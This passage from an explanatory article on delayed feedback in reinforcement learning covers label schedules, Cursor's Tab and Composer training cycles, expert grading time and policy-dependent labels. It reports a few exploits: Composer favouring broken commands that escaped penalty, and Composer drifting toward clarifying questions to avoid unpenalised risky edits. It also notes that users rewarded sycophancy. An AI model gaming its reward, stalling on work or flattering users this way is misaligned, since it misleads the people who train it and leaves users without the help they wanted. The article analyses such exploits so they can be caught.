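Short rounds keep the exploit rare but leave the training hardware idle most of the time, unless the developer has another model to train on it. Taking smaller steps, as in the theoretical guarantees, also limits how far the exploit spreads and keeps the hardware in use, but the policy then learns from cheap feedback about as slowly as it does with short rounds.

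Ziegler and colleagues used a less strict form of waiting. They set a schedule for how many labels they wanted by each point in training, and paused training whenever the labellers fell behind. Three-quarters of the labels still to be collected when training began were due by the halfway point. They also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labellers.

This limited how far the labels could fall behind the policy, but a finished label had no effect until the researchers next retrained the reward model. They did so 19 times during the run. On their schedule for summaries, up to about 100 batches of training passed between versions at the start, and more later. Faster labelling would have helped little unless they had also retrained the reward model more often.

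### Cursor's feedback cycle

Cursor's AI code editor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor collects new data for each step because the policy gradient is correct only for data from the current policy.

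Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the policy does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If it had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

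Cursor updates its larger coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that user feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Collecting data and updating, testing and releasing the model take up the rest of the cycle. They say the short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that older data would increase the risk of the model overdoing a behaviour after it has stopped being useful.

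All of this feedback comes from users, so it corresponds to the cheap feedback in the invented example. If an expert audit took a week, Cursor could release about 34 new versions of Composer before the labels came back. For Tab, the labels would arrive 84 to 112 training steps late. If Cursor waited for the audit before each new version, it would release one a week. Experts would have to finish within a few hours to avoid slowing Composer's present cycle.

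The cycle didn't prevent exploits. Composer sometimes has to issue commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid commands. Training therefore favoured broken commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because those examples never received a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. In another case, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

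If late labels are discarded and most of them are for complicated mistakes, training on the remaining feedback could make those mistakes more common, as Composer's training did with broken commands.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, because users are less forgiving. This is probably true when the code doesn't work. It is less convincing for sycophancy, since OpenAI's users seem to have rewarded the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew. Jackson and colleagues also expect their feedback to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. They think it will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

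### How long grading takes

Comparable measurements of expert grading are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison. When the researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips, they gave 900 answers themselves in less than an hour, or under 4 seconds each. They were about as fast as the contractors, though they knew far more about the system. Grading time seems to depend more on what there is to check than on the grader's expertise.

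A backflip is easy to recognise, but judging a medical answer or a long program may require research or tests. The program tests and chemical syntheses described by Rozanov and colleagues take minutes to weeks. One person can make 5,000 comparisons in about four to seven hours, at 3 to 5 seconds each. If each audit takes half an hour, 5,000 audits would take ten experts more than six weeks.

Bai and colleagues and *Llama 2* describe weekly rounds, but a week is the time between batches and doesn't show how long a person spends on a judgement. The label delay for an audit includes the time spent judging, the time the audit waits in a queue and the time until the trainer uses the result. A developer would have to record all three to know which is worth shortening.

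### Labels that go out of date

An expert's label can go out of date even if it was right at the time. The favourable theoretical results for late feedback assume that the same answer always deserves the same score. That should hold if the expert only checks whether an answer is true, but it may not hold if the expert compares the answer with what the policy usually produces, which can change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) named this problem in the title of their paper, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

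Suppose an answer is worth 0.6 on a fixed scale, and an expert's label is the difference between that value and the policy's current average. When the average is 0.5, the answer gets +0.1. By the time the label arrives, the average has risen to 0.8, and the expert would now give the answer −0.2. The old label therefore encourages an answer that is now below average. An importance weight can't correct this, because it changes how much the label counts but not its sign.

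The same habit could affect how experts judge an exploit. An expert who rarely sees confident mistakes may penalise each one heavily, then become more lenient once most answers contain them. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would get inconsistent feedback on the same behaviour. Developers can reduce the problem by giving experts a written standard or asking them to compare two answers. It is uncertain how much professional auditors drift in this way, but a developer could measure it by mixing previously graded answers into later batches.

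People can also be late to correct a program while it is acting. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied systems in which an expert takes control when a program makes a mistake, and the program then learns to imitate the expert. If the expert takes over just before a car hits a tree, the example shows the program how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

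Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot, with an automated expert that took over after a small, medium or large amount of error had built up. The three sets of training data were the same size. The robot's average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones, and its runs failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

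This is a delay within an episode, not a label delay. The program's difficulty is identifying which of its earlier actions caused the intervention.

Their remedy takes into account how late each intervention was. After taking control of a simulated car, people rated the delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent. The program used these ratings to learn which situations tend to lead to a takeover. On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for cars trained by ordinary imitation, and runs ending in a crash or other failure fell from 85% to 34%. With less accurate delay ratings, the failure rate was 58%. The benefit was smaller at a roundabout. At a junction, the cars failed slightly less often but completed the task no more often.

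For audits, the equivalent information is which version of the policy produced each output and how likely the output was at the time. Saving it takes little storage, and without it a trainer can't calculate an importance weight or choose a checkpoint for a rollback. Zhu and colleagues also expect experts to intervene later as a program improves, because the experts come to trust it to recover from small mistakes. Their experiments assumed this, so the results don't confirm it. But the people supervising the cars did sometimes wait to see whether the program would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.
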